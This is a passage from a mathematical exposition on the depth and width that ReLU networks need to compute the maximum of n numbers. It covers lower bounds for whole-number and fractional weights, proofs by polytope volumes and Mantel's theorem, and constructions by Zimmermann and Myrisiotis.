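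Two hidden layers are the fewest that can compute the maximum of three or more numbers, since one is not enough. The upper and lower bounds on depth now match when the weights may be any real numbers or any fractions.

Such shallow networks are possible because they can subtract the outputs of hidden units. Input-convex networks cannot, and they need n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. The theorem is consistent with Grillo and Montúfar's result that some functions computed by deep networks cannot be computed by any shallower network with generic weights. Two hidden layers can compute those functions, but only if the weights satisfy exact relations that make unwanted folds cancel.

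### Whole-number and decimal weights

If all weights must be whole numbers, the old conjecture is true, and computing the maximum of n numbers requires ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved this in 2023 by comparing volumes of polytopes, or areas in the case of one hidden layer.

A network with one hidden layer and whole-number weights cannot compute max(0, x, y). Suppose one did, with max(0, x, y) = F − G. We can leave out the biases, because they do not matter far from the origin and max(0, x, y) scales with its inputs. The polytopes of F and G are then sums of segments with whole-number coordinates. The polytope of F splits into parallelograms, so its area is a whole number. Since max(0, x, y) + G = F, the polytope of F is also the sum of the polytope of G and the polytope of max(0, x, y), which is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle has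 area ½, and adding whole-number segments to it increases the area by a whole number. The area of F's polytope would therefore also have to be a whole number plus ½, which is a contradiction.

For k hidden layers, the same comparison works in 2ᵏ dimensions, with the volume of the smallest whole-number simplex as the unit. Every polytope that the network can build has an even volume, while the simplex has volume 1. Adding two polytopes creates mixed parts whose volumes are multiples of C(2ᵏ, i) with 0 < i < 2ᵏ, and these binomial coefficients are all even because 2ᵏ is a power of two. The formula for five numbers avoids the contradiction because it first computes twice the maximum, whose simplex has the even volume 2⁴ = 16, and then multiplies by ½ at the end.

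Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended the lower bound to fractional weights in 2025. If a prime p does not divide the denominator of any weight, a network needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. Decimal fractions have denominators whose only prime factors are 2 and 5, so networks with decimal weights need at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers. For the maximum of ten numbers, the lower bound is three hidden layers with decimal weights, but it drops to two if thirds are also allowed.

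If a network with two hidden layers computes the maximum of n numbers, the common denominator of its weights must be divisible by every prime p with p² < n. For n = 100, these primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. According to *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, the weights therefore need about √n bits of precision. The paper's own networks use a number of bits that is polynomial in n.

Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, asks which multiples of the maximum a network with two hidden layers can compute with whole-number weights. For six numbers, the smallest is twice the maximum, so halves are enough to compute the maximum itself, although Myrisiotis's network uses sixths. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple is either 2 or 6, and nobody knows which. If it is 6, any network that computes the maximum of seven numbers with two hidden layers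 needs a weight whose denominator is divisible by 3.

Another lower bound assumes a restriction on where units may fold, instead of on the weights. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho proved that if units may fold only where two inputs are equal, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log log n. The formula for five numbers doesn't meet this condition, because P₁ can also fold where 2x₅ = x₁ + x₂.

### Few layers can mean many units

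A tournament for n numbers uses about 3n units. With only two hidden layers, the known general constructions are much larger. Zimmermann's network for n ≥ 3 numbers has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units in the first hidden layer and 2^O(n log n) in the second. Three networks for the maximum of six numbers show the difference:

| Network | Hidden layers | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 3 | 9, 5 and 3 |
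| Myrisiotis | 2 | 17 and 41 |
| Zimmermann's general formula | 2 | 22 and 315,872 |

The general construction is not the smallest for six numbers. Its first layer consists mainly of units that compute ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ), one for each pair of inputs. Zimmermann also gives a rule for the output weights, but calculating them is infeasible when n is large.

The quadratic width of the first layer is unavoidable, apart from a constant factor. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of roughly n²/8 to compute the maximum of n numbers between 0 and 1. For 1,000 numbers that is about 125,000 units, while a tournament has at most 1,500 in any layer.

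The proof uses a graph whose vertices are the inputs, starting with an edge between every two. Each first-layer unit that depends on two or more inputs removes the edge between one pair of those inputs. Any graph with n vertices and more than n²/4 edges contains a triangle (Mantel's theorem). So if there are few enough such units, more than n²/4 edges remain, and three of the inputs still have all the edges between them.

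Suppose these three inputs tie for the largest value, and the tied value and the other inputs are chosen to avoid coincidences, so that a first-layer unit can switch at this point only if it depends on the three tied inputs alone. Any such unit would have deleted one of the triangle's edges, so no such unit exists. The first layer is therefore affine near this point, and the second layer alone would have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which one hidden layer cannot do. This argument rules out first layers with up to about n²/4 units, but Safran's proof loses a factor of 2 when it extends the network from the unit cube to all inputs.

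*Every Layer Counts* (2026) applies the same local argument to a function that three hidden layers can compute. The function has many marked points, and any network with two hidden layers that computes it must have a first-layer unit that switches near each point. An extra layer can therefore reduce the width even though it is never necessary.

The number of units a general function needs depends on its number of pieces, p. If the function is convex, a tournament of its pieces takes about 3p units and ⌈log₂ p⌉ hidden layers, whatever the number of inputs. If it is not convex, we can use Wang and Sun's sum of maxima. In 2025, Bakaev and colleagues gave O(p^(d+1)) as the best known bound on the number of maxima for d inputs, so a function of two inputs with 100 pieces may need on the order of a million maxima. With two inputs, each is a maximum of three numbers, which Zimmermann's formula computes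 with hidden layers of 7 and 5 units.

For a fixed number of inputs, two hidden layers with O(p^(d+1)) units are thus enough for any function with p pieces. A network with s hidden units has at most 2ˢ activation patterns, so a function with p pieces needs at least log₂ p units. Between these bounds, the number of units a function needs depends on more than its number of pieces. For example, the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues produces at least 35,000 linear regions with only 30 hidden units.
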